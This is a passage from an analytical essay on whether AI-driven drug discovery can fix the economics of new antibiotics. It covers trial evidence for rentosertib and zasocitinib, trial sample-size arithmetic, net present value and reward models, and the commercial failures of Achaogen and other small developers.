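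AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) lists serious adverse events in seven of the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and three of the 17 on placebo. Groups this small could easily differ that much by chance. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* reports no treatment-related serious events at that dose. This is compatible with the seven events because "treatment-related" covers only those that investigators judge the drug to have caused. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

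A larger trial should settle much of this. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had dosed the first phase 3 patient. According to AIAIAI.FYI, about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres are due to receive rentosertib or placebo for a year, with the main results expected in October 2029.

Those dates show that AI has removed little of the total time. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* puts the start of phase 1 in 2022, about 30 months after Insilico identified the target. The phase 3 results would therefore arrive nine or ten years after the project began, close to the average time antibacterials take from discovery to authorisation. Insilico says in *AI Meets IPF* that it now reaches a drug candidate in 13 months on average, against an industry norm of two and a half to four years. Saving one to three years is worthwhile, but the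 trials still take most of the decade.

### Zasocitinib

The evidence for zasocitinib is far stronger, but the role of AI is less clear. The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on immune signals and helps cause psoriasis. In two phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients taking zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 people in the phase 3 programme.

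Takeda, which owns zasocitinib, also tested it against deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same enzyme. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports completely clear skin in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% on deucravacitinib, or about one extra patient with clear skin for every four or five treated. The FDA should decide on approval in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

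Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, assessed more than 13,000 compounds with physics-based simulation and machine learning. The most rigorous simulations of this kind gradually turn one molecule into another, once inside the protein and once in water, and compare the energies to predict which binds more tightly. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* puts their accuracy at roughly one kilocalorie per mole in favourable cases, or a fivefold error in binding strength. This is accurate enough to help chemists choose which compounds to make next.

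Stein Gold, who led the comparison trial, attributes the better results partly to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2. If that is right, computation probably helped, because selectivity depends on differences in binding. But the target was already known, and Nimbus's head of research says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

The label's meaning varies in other cases too. Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to optimise GB-0895, an asthma antibody, and reportedly dosed its first phase 3 patient in January 2026. Insilico nevertheless called its September trial the world's first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* counts a drug only if AI chose or designed both its target and its molecule, and lists only rentosertib as having reached phase 3. Changing the definition can therefore raise or lower AI's apparent success rate.

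Both leading cases also come from fields where a successful drug can earn a lot. An estimated 64 million people worldwide have psoriasis (Everson, 2026, *Takeda’s zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance*), and the headline of *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) puts a $4 billion price on the drug. According to Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023), market forces steer research towards cancer and immune diseases, while many projects on infectious disease struggle for funding. Companies using AI have mostly followed the same incentives, so the absence of antibiotics from the trial record is weak evidence about whether AI can find good ones.

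### Whether antibiotics lack candidates

There doesn't seem to be a general shortage of antibiotic candidates. WHO counted 232 products in preclinical development. At the success rates given earlier (30% from preclinical testing into trials and 16.3% from phase 1 to approval), these would produce about 11 approved drugs if somebody paid for every trial.

Good candidates are much scarcer. WHO counts 15 innovative products in trials, five of which also target the most critical bacteria. At the same 16.3% success rate, two or three of the 15 would be approved, including about one of the five. These estimates are somewhat low because some of the products have already passed phase 1. Akhila Kosaraju, who runs the AI antibiotics non-profit Phare Bio, puts the chance of approval from phase 1 lower, at about one in ten. That estimate appears in an article for GARDP (2026), a non-profit partnership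 that develops antibiotics.

Kosaraju argues that developers should test fewer but better drug candidates, using models to predict toxicity, behaviour in the body and resistance before they commit to trials. She concedes that good training data are scarce for many of these properties.

Better results in phase 1 might matter more for antibiotics than for most drugs. Researchers can grow the bacterium that an antibiotic targets and attack it directly, so they are less likely to discover in phase 2 that they misunderstood the disease. Toxicity is a common reason for dropping antibiotic candidates, and a model trained on drug-like properties might reduce it.

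WHO found that about 90% of the companies doing preclinical antibacterial work had fewer than 50 employees. A firm of that size can take a molecule through animal tests, but it will usually need a partner or a lot of new funding to run a phase 3 trial.

### Why antibiotic trials are slow

Antibiotic trials are slow mainly because investigators struggle to find enough suitable patients. Treatment lasts only days or a couple of weeks, and doctors usually know the outcome within about a month. In rentosertib's phase 3 trial, by comparison, each patient takes the drug for a year.

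Non-inferiority trials need a lot of them. When a new drug and the standard one are equally good, the approximate number of patients needed in each group is

n = 10.5 × 2p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the cure rate and d is the margin, the largest shortfall that the regulator will accept. The 10.5 comes from allowing a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that is worse by the full margin and a 90% chance of passing one that is equally good. With a cure rate of 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, each group needs about 340 patients. If only 60% of those enrolled turn out to have the right infection, the trial has to recruit more than 1,100 people. By the same standards, a trial could detect the difference between zasocitinib and deucravacitinib with about 70 patients in each group.

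A more effective antibiotic can be tested in fewer patients. If the new drug cured 85% of patients instead of 80%, the same non-inferiority test would need only about 135 patients in each group. But a developer that plans for 85% and is wrong will probably get an inconclusive result, so it is safer to recruit the larger number. And where the old drug already cures most patients, even an excellent new one can't improve on it by much.

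A new drug should have its largest advantage in patients whose infections resist the old ones. A trial in these patients could be small. If existing treatment cured half of them and the new drug cured three quarters, about 75 patients per group would be enough. But if only 1% of infections resist every first-line drug, investigators would have to screen about 15,000 infections to enrol 150 patients, even if everyone eligible agreed to take part. Plazomicin's developer tried to run a trial in patients with highly resistant infections but could not enrol enough people.

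Urgency makes recruitment harder. A patient with a severe bloodstream infection needs treatment within hours, while a standard culture often takes two days or more to identify the bacterium and show which drugs it resists. Investigators who enrol patients straight away will include many with the wrong infection. If they wait for the result, the patients will already have taken other antibiotics, which makes it harder to tell what the new drug did. Some patients are also too ill to consent, so staff have to quickly find a relative who can consent for them.

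### What AI could speed up

Faster diagnosis looks like AI's most useful contribution to trials. Kosaraju writes that AI tools using bacterial genes, medical images and health records are beginning to shorten the wait to identify resistant infections. A reliable test that gave results within an hour or two would let investigators enrol the right patients before other drugs confuse the trial's results. In the example above, raising the share of recruits with the right infection from 60% to 90% would cut recruitment from more than 1,100 people to about 750. Trials of the rarest resistant infections would still need many hospitals, because faster diagnosis would not increase the number of cases.

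Companies also use AI to write trial documents and report that it saves a lot of time. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* lists Merck's claim that a first draft of a clinical study report now takes 80 hours instead of 180, and similar claims from Pfizer and Novo Nordisk. Nobody has independently replicated these results. One software vendor says it usually takes 83 days to get from closing the trial database to an approved report, so even instant reports would save less than three months per trial.

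Investors disagree about how much drug development will change. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners told Primack and Rychlewski that better biological data, regulatory reform and eventually quantum computing would transform the industry. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital expects AI to help with statistics and paperwork but not with opening hundreds of trial sites, negotiating with them and enrolling patients. For antibiotics, Salehizadeh's doubts seem better founded, at least for the next few years. Hospitals have to train staff and keep the trial drug ready at all hours, and the developer pays for this even in months with no eligible patients.

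## Economic models of cheaper and faster discovery

A company will normally pay for antibiotic trials only if it expects the drug to earn back the money and compensate investors for the wait and the risk. Economic models that estimate these returns suggest that cheaper discovery does little to make a drug with small sales profitable. Fewer failures and cheaper trials would help more, but probably not enough to replace public payments.

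### Why developers decide again at each stage

Net present value is expected future income minus expected costs, both discounted to today's value. Discounting reflects what investors could earn elsewhere. At 10% a year, a dollar that arrives in 16 years is worth about 22 cents today, so the later years of an antibiotic's sales add little to its net present value.

At the start of each stage of development, a company should go ahead if

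p × V > C,

where C is the cost of the stage, p is the chance that the drug passes it, and V is the value in today's money of a drug that has passed. Money already spent doesn't appear, because the company can't recover it whatever it decides. Suppose one company spent $20 million finding a molecule and another got the same molecule free from an AI model. Both face the same decision about trials.

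A drug becomes more valuable with each stage of development it passes, because it has one less chance to fail. *Analytical Framework for Examining the Value of Antibacterial Products* (Sertkaya, Eyraud and colleagues, 2014), a study for the US health department, gives the example of a hypothetical drug whose expected value rises from $62 million before preclinical work to about $1.3 billion while it waits for the regulator's decision.

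Investors can also reason backwards from the trials. If the trials would lose money, a profit-seeking owner will abandon the candidate, so the candidate is worth nothing and discovering it brings no return, however little discovery costs. A grant that covers the trials can change this, as can a reasonable hope that governments will pay more for antibiotics by the time the drug is approved.

### A worked example

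In this example, with illustrative figures, a drug candidate is about to enter human trials. It has a 25% chance of approval, which would take six years. If regulators approve it, it will sell $50 million a year for ten years, and its owner will have post-approval costs of $35 million a year. The discount rate is 10%.

These assumptions are fairly favorable to the developer. The historical success rate from phase 1 is only 16.3%. *Antimicrobial Drugs Market Returns Analysis* (Sertkaya, Franz and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that post-approval costs are at least $242 million over the first five years on the US market, or about $48 million a year.

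The drug would bring in $15 million a year after costs. At 10%, ten years of such payments are worth 6.14 times one payment, or $92 million on the day of approval. That is worth $52 million when trials start six years earlier, and $13 million after allowing for the chance of failure:

0.25 × $15 million × 6.14 ÷ 1.10⁶ ≈ $13 million.

If expected trial costs are $50 million in today's money, the project loses about $37 million. This calculation leaves out discovery costs, so the project would lose that much even if discovery were free. To break even, it would need sales of about $93 million a year, which few antibiotics reach. *Sizing A Market Entry Reward for the Development of New Antibiotics* (Evans, Meyer and Conti, 2024) cites average worldwide sales of $46 million a year for antibiotics launched between 2010 and 2020, and a median of $16 million.

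The Milken Institute's *From Resistance to Resilience* estimates that an antibiotic bringing in $50 million a year would take over 30 years to repay its development costs. This is optimistic if it leaves out post-approval costs. If those costs left only $15 million a year, repaying the implied $1.5 billion would take a century, even without interest.

If the drug in the example wins approval, its owner should still market it, because the trial money is already spent and the drug is worth $92 million. An antibiotic can therefore stay on sale, perhaps under a new owner that bought it cheaply, even if investors would not have funded its trials had they known what it would earn.

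### Fewer failures

Doubling the chance of approval to 50% would lower the break-even point to about $64 million a year if expected trial costs stayed at $50 million. But those costs would rise, because drugs that would have failed early would go on to larger and more expensive trials.

To see how much this matters, suppose phase 1 costs $10 million, phase 2 costs $24 million and phase 3 costs $80 million, all in today's money. If 62.5% of candidates pass phase 1, half of those pass phase 2, and 80% of the drugs that enter phase 3 win approval, the overall chance is 25%. The expected cost is

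$10 million + 0.625 × $24 million + 0.3125 × $80 million = $50 million.

If every candidate passes phase 1 and 62.5% pass phase 2, the chance of approval doubles, but the expected cost rises to $84 million because twice as many candidates reach phase 3. The break-even point is then about $83 million a year, so about two thirds of the apparent gain disappears.

Break-even sales also depend on where failures occur. AI-found drugs for other diseases seem to pass phase 1 more often than usual. If the phase 1 pass rate rose from 62.5% to 90% and nothing else changed, break-even sales would fall only from $93 million to $89 million, because a phase 1 failure is fairly cheap. If instead every drug that entered phase 3 won approval, break-even sales would fall to $81 million. A model that could predict late failures before trials began would be more valuable than one that mainly improved phase 1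 results, but harder to build.

### Faster development

Faster approval adds the most value to drugs with high sales. If approval takes four years instead of six, with the other assumptions unchanged, the value of a drug that sells $200 million a year rises from $93 million to $123 million at the start of trials. A drug that sells $50 million a year gains less than $3 million and still loses $34 million overall. Even immediate approval wouldn't make it profitable, because its expected income would be $23 million against trial costs of $50 million.

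If a drug's yearly sales are lower than its yearly post-approval costs, earlier approval leaves its owner slightly worse off. A drug that brings in $30 million a year and costs $35 million loses $5 million a year, and with earlier approval the losses start sooner. The owner would do better to stop selling the drug, if obligations to regulators and customers allowed that.

Faster development can also leave more years of patent protection after approval. Two extra years of sales would add about $1.7 million to the expected income of the $50 million drug, which is still far too little. Quicker trials may also reduce staff costs, and that could matter more than the earlier income.

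In the 2014 study, Sertkaya and colleagues tested the effect of speed for six kinds of infection. They estimated what a new antibiotic would be worth to a developer at the start of preclinical work, using a discount rate of 11%, and asked what it would take to raise that value to $100 million. They call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, though some experts they interviewed regarded it as a tipping point for small companies. The last column below shows how short total development would have to be to reach the threshold without other help.

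| Infection | Value to developer | Value to society | Years to market in the model | Years needed to reach $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle ear | −$3 million | $0.5 billion | 10.5 | No solution |
| Skin | $27 million | $0.6 billion | 9.0 | About 3.5 |
| Pneumonia caught outside hospital | $37 million | $9.4 billion | 9.5 | About 4 |
| Abdomen | $9 million | $1.1 billion | 9.9 | No solution |
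| Urinary tract | $22 million | $6.1 billion | 9.9 | About 2 |
| Pneumonia caught in hospital | −$4 million | $12.2 billion | 12.0 | No solution |

The model assumes that the work before human trials takes 5.5 years. If AI cut that to zero, drugs for skin infections and for pneumonia caught outside hospital would just about reach the threshold, but the other four would fall short. This assumption is generous to AI, since animal studies of toxicity take time however quickly AI designs the molecule.

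The result also depends on high sales. The study's assumptions about market size and market share imply that a new antibiotic would sell between about $540 million and $1.45 billion a year a decade after launch. The team modeled sales growth on that of Cubicin, an antibiotic that earned about $915 million in 2012. At the sales new antibiotics have actually achieved, speed alone would almost certainly not be enough for any of the six infections.

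The value to society is very uncertain, with the study's estimates for a hospital pneumonia drug ranging from about $1 billion to $161 billion. Still, of the drugs studied, this one has the highest average value to society and the lowest value to its developer. Hospital pneumonia kills many patients, but the phase 3 trial takes over three years and costs about $101 million, roughly three times as much as a trial for skin infections.

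Evans and colleagues doubt that development time and cost keep investors away from antibiotics, because investors put large sums into other medicines that take longer and cost more to develop. In their view, investors stay away because a successful antibiotic is worth so little.

### How large a payment developers would need

Economists can use the same calculation that values a drug at given sales to work out how much a government would have to pay for the project to break even. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, says that a payment that is too small attracts no serious developers and one that is too large wastes public money.

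DRIVE-AB, a European consortium of academics and companies, studied market entry rewards, a series of payments to a developer whose antibiotic wins approval and meets a defined public health need. In return, the developer must promise to supply the drug, make it fairly available and support its careful use. According to BioWorld, the consortium proposed $1 billion per drug, paid as $200 million a year for five years on top of sales. Its simulation predicted 16 to 20 truly innovative antibiotics over 30 years with the rewards, compared with four without them.

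Four of the drugs would have arrived anyway, so a government that rewarded all 16 to 20 would pay roughly $1.3 billion for each additional one. It would also have to pay for research. The Healthcare Economist (2021) blog reports that DRIVE-AB recommended another $800 million in push funding.

Later estimates are higher. Outterson (2021) concludes in *Estimating The Appropriate Size Of Global Pull Incentives For Antibacterial Medicines* that a highly innovative antibacterial needs several billion dollars in extra revenue worldwide, minus any grants for its clinical development. In a newsletter about the paper, Outterson (2021) gives a best estimate of $3.1 billion if the payments replace sales income, with a range of $2.2 billion to $4.8 billion. If the developer keeps its sales income, the best estimate is $1.6 billion. This second arrangement would not necessarily cost a health system less,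 because hospitals would still have to buy the drug.

Outterson helped write two of the earlier reports and says that the payments proposed in these and other reports were too small. The reports used unrealistically low figures for manufacturing and post-approval costs, and overly high figures for sales and preclinical success. Most of these errors concern what happens after discovery. Outterson runs CARB-X, so he has some interest in larger payments, but he published the whole model so that others could check and change it.

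Evans and colleagues took a venture investor's view and calculated the internal rate of return, the discount rate at which a project's net present value is zero. They estimate that a developer needs $260 million a year for ten years after approval to earn an 11% return. A 6% return requires $150 million a year, and an 18% return $500 million. Much of the disagreement about the right payment may therefore be about what return investors will accept.

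| Estimate | Payment per new antibiotic | Treatment of sales income |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE-AB | $1 billion over five years | Developer keeps it |
| Outterson, partial delinkage | $1.6 billion | Developer keeps it |
| Outterson, full delinkage | $3.1 billion | Payment replaces it |
| Evans and colleagues | $2.6 billion over ten years | Payer may deduct it |

In the worked example, a much smaller payment of $43 million a year on top of sales, or $430 million over ten years, would cover the loss. The published models give larger figures mainly because they start earlier, when most candidates have yet to fail, and because they generally assume higher costs. *Incentivising New Antibiotics*, from the health economics research group OHE, quotes a still higher figure of $4.2 billion from Outterson's work for a payment that covers the entire development process.

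Evans and colleagues would offer less for drugs already in late trials, since much of the risk has passed. This could save a lot of money, but a government that paid only for late-stage drugs would give investors no reason to start new ones.

### AI-guided search

The models discussed so far treat the chance of success as fixed. *Artificial intelligence and scientific discovery* (2024), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, examines how better predictions would change that chance. In their model, a researcher faces a huge number of possible designs and must pay to test each one to learn whether it works. A prediction model ranks the designs, and the researcher tests them in order until one succeeds or the next test is no longer worth its cost.

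If h is the predicted chance that the next design works, V is the value of a success and c is the cost of a test, the researcher should continue while

h × V > c.

Better predictions let researchers test good designs earlier. If every design has a 5% chance of working, a researcher needs 20 tests on average to find one that works. If a model can find designs with a 50% chance, the average falls to two. The researcher is then more likely to succeed before giving up, spends less on tests and finishes sooner.

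In early antibiotic discovery, laboratory tests are so cheap that almost any plausible molecule is worth testing, and prediction helps mainly by widening the search.

Clinical trials are a much harder case. In the worked example, taking a drug through all three phases costs $114 million, and approval is worth $52 million when trials begin. Testing the drug would lose money at any value of h, even if success were certain. For a drug that sells $200 million a year, approval is worth about $572 million. A candidate with a 20% chance of approval would be worth testing even if failure came only after all three phases. Good predictions could be very valuable here because they would separate candidates with more than a 20% chance from those with less.

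V may also fall as AI improves. If several companies use similar models to find good drugs for the same infection, they have to share a small number of patients. Evans and colleagues note that splitting a public reward among the companies creates the same problem. Paying each company in full multiplies the cost.

Agrawal and colleagues add that better predictions may achieve little unless investment in testing also grows. Patients don't benefit from a ranked list of promising molecules if nobody can afford to test the top candidates.

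### Bottlenecks

Some production models make this dependence explicit. In the strictest version, output is limited by whichever step has the least capacity:

new drugs per year = min(D, T, M),

where D is the number of drugs that discovery could support, T is the number that trials could bring to approval, and M is the number that buyers will pay enough to keep on sale. If D is 20, T is five and M is two, patients get two new drugs a year. Doubling D changes nothing, and neither does doubling T. Doubling M gives patients four.

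The strict version is too pessimistic about AI because better discovery can improve later steps. A less toxic molecule fails less often, so the same trial budget produces more approvals. Economists allow for this with functions in which a plentiful step partly makes up for a scarce one. A simple example with two steps is

output = 2 ÷ (1/D + 1/T),

where D and T now measure the capacity of discovery and of everything after it, and both start at 1. Making discovery ten times as productive raises output by 82%. Making it infinitely productive only doubles output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a similar point about whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017): essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back growth even when AI transforms the others.

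Nobody has measured how well these steps substitute for one another in antibiotics, so the 82% is only an illustration. The pipeline suggests that finding molecules in general isn't the limiting step, although innovative ones are scarce.

### Do AI's savings come too early?

Henry Skinner and Cesar de la Fuente argued in a 2026 opinion article in Stat that AI's largest savings come long before the stage at which the market fails. Skinner runs the AMR Action Fund, which invests in antibiotic developers. According to the fund's summary of the argument, *AI could revolutionize antibiotics, but the market is standing in the way*, AI can find hits, assess toxicity, improve molecules and help laboratories choose which candidates should get scarce resources. It can't make hospitals use more of a drug that they are deliberately holding back, or pay more for it.

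The published models leave out the cost of finding the first compound that acts on a target, known as a hit. Evans and colleagues start their calculation with a hit already in hand, so their $2.6 billion excludes the cost of screening. A developer would need that much even if an AI model supplied the hit for free. Outterson's model also starts after the first hit.

The 2014 study, which includes screening, uses an industry estimate of $18.5 million for preclinical spending per drug. Finding a hit accounts for $1 million of that. Chemists spend another $10 million improving the best leads, so AI could save more there than in the initial search.

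Revenue also explains more of the gap in value between antibiotics and other medicines than development cost does. MedCity News reported in 2019 on a London School of Economics estimate that a new antibiotic had a net present value of about −$50 million, compared with about $1 billion for a new arthritis drug. Ramanan Laxminarayan, who directs a research centre on disease and economics, told the outlet that what health systems paid for antibiotics was a larger problem than the cost of developing them. Brad Spellberg, a specialist in resistant infections, said that grants and other public support already let developers get from discovery to phase 3 without using their own capital. If so, cheaper discovery through AI would partly replace help that some companies already receive.

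Sertkaya and colleagues estimated in a 2022 study that preclinical work accounts for 79% of the full expected cost of a new antimicrobial. Saving $1 million on preclinical work cuts that cost by an average of $30.7 million, compared with $15.6 million for the same saving in phase 3.

Cheaper preclinical work matters a great deal to anyone planning to finance antibiotics from scratch. Only 15.5% of preclinical projects lead to an approved drug, so each approved drug has to cover the cost of about six and a half projects. Investors also wait longest for a return on early spending, and at a required return of 11% a year, that wait multiplies the cost nearly fivefold.

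But the 79% rests on a weak assumption. Companies publish little about preclinical spending, so Sertkaya and colleagues set it at about 45% of the cost of clinical trials, or $40 million per antimicrobial on average. One industry expert told them that finding a molecule with clinical and market potential cost about $2 million. If that were the whole preclinical cost, the full expected cost of a drug would fall from $1.5 billion to roughly $350 million, and AI could save much less. They acknowledge that their results are very sensitive to the preclinical cost.

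The calculation also applies to new projects, not existing candidates. A cheaper preclinical stage reduces the reward needed to start a project, but it doesn't make trials worthwhile for a molecule that already exists, and antibiotic developers have many of those. Skinner and de la Fuente are right in this narrower sense.

Their argument is weaker against AI that affects the trials themselves. Companies predict toxicity before trials, but much of the benefit comes later, when they avoid paying for a trial that would have failed. The Milken Institute and Kosaraju of Phare Bio make similar cases for this benefit. The institute reports that early AI projects produced compounds with up to 16 times the potency and a tenth of the toxicity of those from traditional screening. These laboratory gains may not carry over to patients, but they are aimed at the right problem, which is failed trials.

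The table applies several such improvements to the worked example. Discovery is free in every row.

| Change | Chance of approval | Expected trial cost | Break-even sales per year | Yearly payment needed on top of $50 million in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $50 million | $93 million | $43 million |
| Phase 1 pass rate rises to 90% | 36% | $68 million | $89 million | $39 million |
| Approval comes two years sooner | 25% | $50 million | $83 million | $33 million |
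| No candidate fails | 100% | $114 million | $68 million | $18 million |
| Trials cost half as much | 25% | $25 million | $64 million | $14 million |
| No candidate fails and trials cost half as much | 100% | $57 million | $51 million | $1 million |

Perfect selection would cut the necessary payment by more than half, but it can't remove the cost of testing the drug that succeeds. Halving the cost of trials would reduce the payment slightly more. The drug comes close to breaking even only with both, and perfect selection is far beyond any current model. No improvement before approval can bring break-even sales below $35 million, because the owner has to cover post-approval costs every year.

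These results depend on the illustrative trial costs. If trials were much more expensive, halving their cost would be worth more in dollars, and so would avoiding failures. Evans and colleagues found that the chance of passing each phase affected the required reward considerably more than the cost of the phase did. They compared changes of 10% in each, which is closer to what AI might plausibly achieve soon than an end to all failures.

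AI might also help by finding better drugs that sell more. Sertkaya and colleagues found in the 2022 study that antimicrobials with more added clinical benefit tended to have higher early sales. But even the highest-ranked group averaged only $42 million over its first nine quarters, compared with $1,041 million for the highest-ranked cancer drugs.

Evans and colleagues put the required payment at $260 million a year, while recent antibiotics average $46 million in annual sales. The income a developer needs is approximately proportional to what it spends, so as a rough estimate, the cost of producing an approved drug would have to drop by more than four fifths before ordinary sales could replace the payment. Including post-approval costs would make the necessary drop larger. A drop that large would require much cheaper trials as well as cheaper discovery.

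Smaller savings would still help governments. If AI cut the cost per approved drug by a third, a reward of $2.6 billion could fall to about $1.7 billion, and the same budget could support three drugs instead of two. But developers need to know the size of the reward years before approval, and Evans and colleagues warn that investors will hold back if they fear that a government may withdraw it. A government could perhaps lower the reward as costs fall, but only for drugs that have not yet entered trials.

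## What happened to companies after their antibiotics were approved

The economic models suggest that a new antibiotic can lose money even after approval, and company accounts support this. Most small companies that have won US approval for an antibiotic since 2010 have gone bankrupt or lost money for their investors. The reason is less clear. Hospitals may have paid too little for valuable drugs, or the drugs may have offered too little benefit over those hospitals already had.

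### Achaogen and plazomicin

*Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin* (Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth, 2024) gives the fullest account of one such failure, that of the Californian company Achaogen. It draws on the company's audited accounts, investor calls and bankruptcy papers, and on interviews with seven experts. Most small developers disclose too little for this kind of study, but Achaogen had to publish its finances after it sold shares to the public in 2014.

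Plazomicin is an aminoglycoside, one of an old class of antibiotics that can damage the kidneys and hearing. Achaogen's chemists modified an existing aminoglycoside to withstand the enzymes bacteria use to disable such drugs. The main target was carbapenem-resistant Enterobacterales (CRE), gut bacteria that survive carbapenems, the antibiotics doctors often rely on for serious infections.

Achaogen raised about $770 million between 2004 and 2019.

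| Source of money | Share | Largest contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Private investors and lenders | 71% | $74 million from the 2014 flotation, $287 million from later share sales |
| Public agencies | 26% | $106 million from US agencies up to 2013, then $96 million from BARDA, the US biodefence research agency |
| Philanthropy | 3% | $13.6 million from Wellcome, $10 million from the Gates Foundation |

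This total overstates the cost of plazomicin because it includes Achaogen's work on other drugs. Advisory Board (2020) puts plazomicin's development cost at $300 million. Public agencies paid for much of the earlier testing. From 2016, most of the money came from investors, who were also the only available source of funding for the launch.

Achaogen had told investors in 2014 that it hoped to sell plazomicin for severe CRE infections of the lungs, blood, abdomen and urinary tract. In the larger of its two late-stage trials, plazomicin was no worse than meropenem, a carbapenem, for complicated urinary tract infections. The smaller trial compared it with colistin in patients with serious CRE infections. Investigators screened about 2,000 people to enrol 39, according to AMR.Solutions. Patients on plazomicin had a lower rate of death or serious complications, but the FDA considered the sample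 too small and refused to approve the drug for CRE infections in general. Achaogen hoped to use a special route for drugs that serve small groups of patients, but it lost its appeal.

In June 2018 the FDA approved plazomicin only for complicated urinary infections in adults with few or no other options. It attached ten conditions, including two studies in children, five years of monitoring for resistance, a study in dialysis patients and a test to measure the drug in patients' blood.

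Achaogen's IPO documents cited an expert panel that thought a new drug for resistant infections could justify $15,000 a course. The company charged about $4,955 for its drug, plazomicin, in line with rival drugs. A bank analyst had forecast US sales of $63 million after approval, plus $3 million in European royalties. Sales in 2018 were $0.8 million, equivalent to about 160 courses at the list price. The comparison is a little unfair because plazomicin went on sale only in July and hospitals often take months to decide whether to stock a new drug.

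Achaogen's costs peaked in the same year. It spent $103 million on research and development, including the trials and early manufacturing, and $71 million on administration, sales and marketing. Its cash fell from $145 million to $31 million. The company cut sales and medical staff to save money, but the cuts cost $23 million and left about 30% of its existing customers with nobody to look after them.

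Achaogen also had a $49.8 million loan agreement with Silicon Valley Bank. In December 2018 the bank became worried about the company's cash and changed the terms. It blocked $25 million of Achaogen's money as security and set financial targets. If Achaogen missed them, or if its prospects deteriorated, the bank could seize the company's cash and property and start bankruptcy proceedings. Achaogen raised another $13.6 million from investors in February 2019, which it expected to last about three months. It filed for bankruptcy on 15 April.

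Achaogen's assets sold for $16 million at auction, about 2% of what it had raised. Cipla, an Indian company, paid $4.65 million upfront for the rights to plazomicin outside China, and the Chinese company Sihuan paid $4.5 million for the rights in China. Ryan Cirz, a lead researcher at Achaogen, said afterwards, "We got everything right, and it still didn't work." He may be right about the science, but the business plan relied on a price and a range of approved uses that Achaogen never got.

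Plazomicin has remained hard to obtain, although US agencies put about $200 million into the company that developed it. Cipla withdrew its application for European approval in 2020 because it saw no commercial prospects, although AMR.Solutions says the European regulator was willing to approve the drug. Sihuan predicted sales of $313 million for 2022 but sold its rights that June without having launched the drug. By early 2024, US hospitals could order plazomicin only through specialist distributors, and doctors in some other countries could request it for individual patients. Cipla launched it in India in May 2025. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Antimicrobial Resistance Benchmark 2026* reports that Cipla has not registered it in any other low- or middle-income country.

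### What it costs to keep an antibiotic on sale

In their AMR.Solutions account, John Rex and Kevin Outterson use Achaogen's experience to estimate post-approval costs at about $350 million over the first ten years. This excludes any repayment to investors.

Covering $35 million a year would take about 7,000 courses of plazomicin at list price. The US has about 13,100 CRE patients a year, according to official figures that Krause (2021) cites in *The Post-Approval Challenges of Antimicrobial Development*. If plazomicin had been sold only for CRE, more than half of these patients would have had to receive it, even though doctors had several other new drugs to choose from.

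Krause, who used to work at Achaogen, gives higher costs for the first five years alone:

| Cost over five years (millions of dollars) | One approved use | Two uses, some safety concerns | Several uses, wide use expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Answering doctors' questions and other medical support | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Studies in children | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Another phase 3 trial | 0 | 50 | 75 |
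| Other studies, monitoring and laboratory tests | 17 | 20 | 22 |
| Total | 242 | 420 | 622 |

These totals leave out sales staff, marketing and the cost of running the company. The laboratory tests in the last row of costs show whether the drug works against a patient's bacteria. Without them, doctors have little reason to try a new antibiotic when a familiar one might work.

Manufacturing accounts for roughly 60% of each total. It takes about two years to turn raw materials into finished medicine and distribute it, so a company has to pay for stock long before it knows how much hospitals will buy. AI might reduce manufacturing costs if developers used it to choose molecules that are easier to make. The saving would be limited because the company would still have to reserve factory capacity and hold stock for unpredictable demand.

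Krause estimates that a typical new antibiotic loses a total of $420 million before its yearly income covers its yearly costs, in about the seventh year. Krause's slides describe this as an average across many products, but an article for GARDP (2020) that gives the same loss says it comes from three anonymous examples, which is much weaker evidence.

A small company can rarely raise that much. At the end of 2020, ten listed companies that worked only on antibiotics or similar drugs had an average market value of $176 million. Krause says that small companies can usually sell new shares worth about 20% of their value at a time, which would bring in about $35 million. Raising money is also harder around launch, when companies with a single product lose 40% of their market value on average as early investors sell and new ones wait for evidence of sales. Investors who buy at launch can expect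 the company to issue more shares later, which would reduce their stake. They therefore have good reason to wait, even if they think the drug could eventually pay for itself.

### Other small companies

In *Written Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee, Outterson (2026) listed the 11 antibiotics for which small companies, ten in all, had won US approval in the previous decade. The outcomes for the five companies with the earliest approvals are fairly well documented.

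| Company | Antibiotic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Achaogen | Plazomicin | Bankrupt in April 2019 |
| Melinta | Delafloxacin and meropenem-vaborbactam | Bankrupt in December 2019 |
| Tetraphase | Eravacycline | Sold in 2020 for little more than its cash |
| Nabriva | Lefamulin | Declared commercial failure in 2023 |
| Paratek | Omadacycline | Survived with a government contract, then sold for $462 million in 2023 |

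Melinta blamed slow sales and high costs, according to Advisory Board. *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria* reports that Tetraphase was once worth $1.8 billion on the stock market. The company's buyers in 2020 in effect paid nothing for eravacycline.

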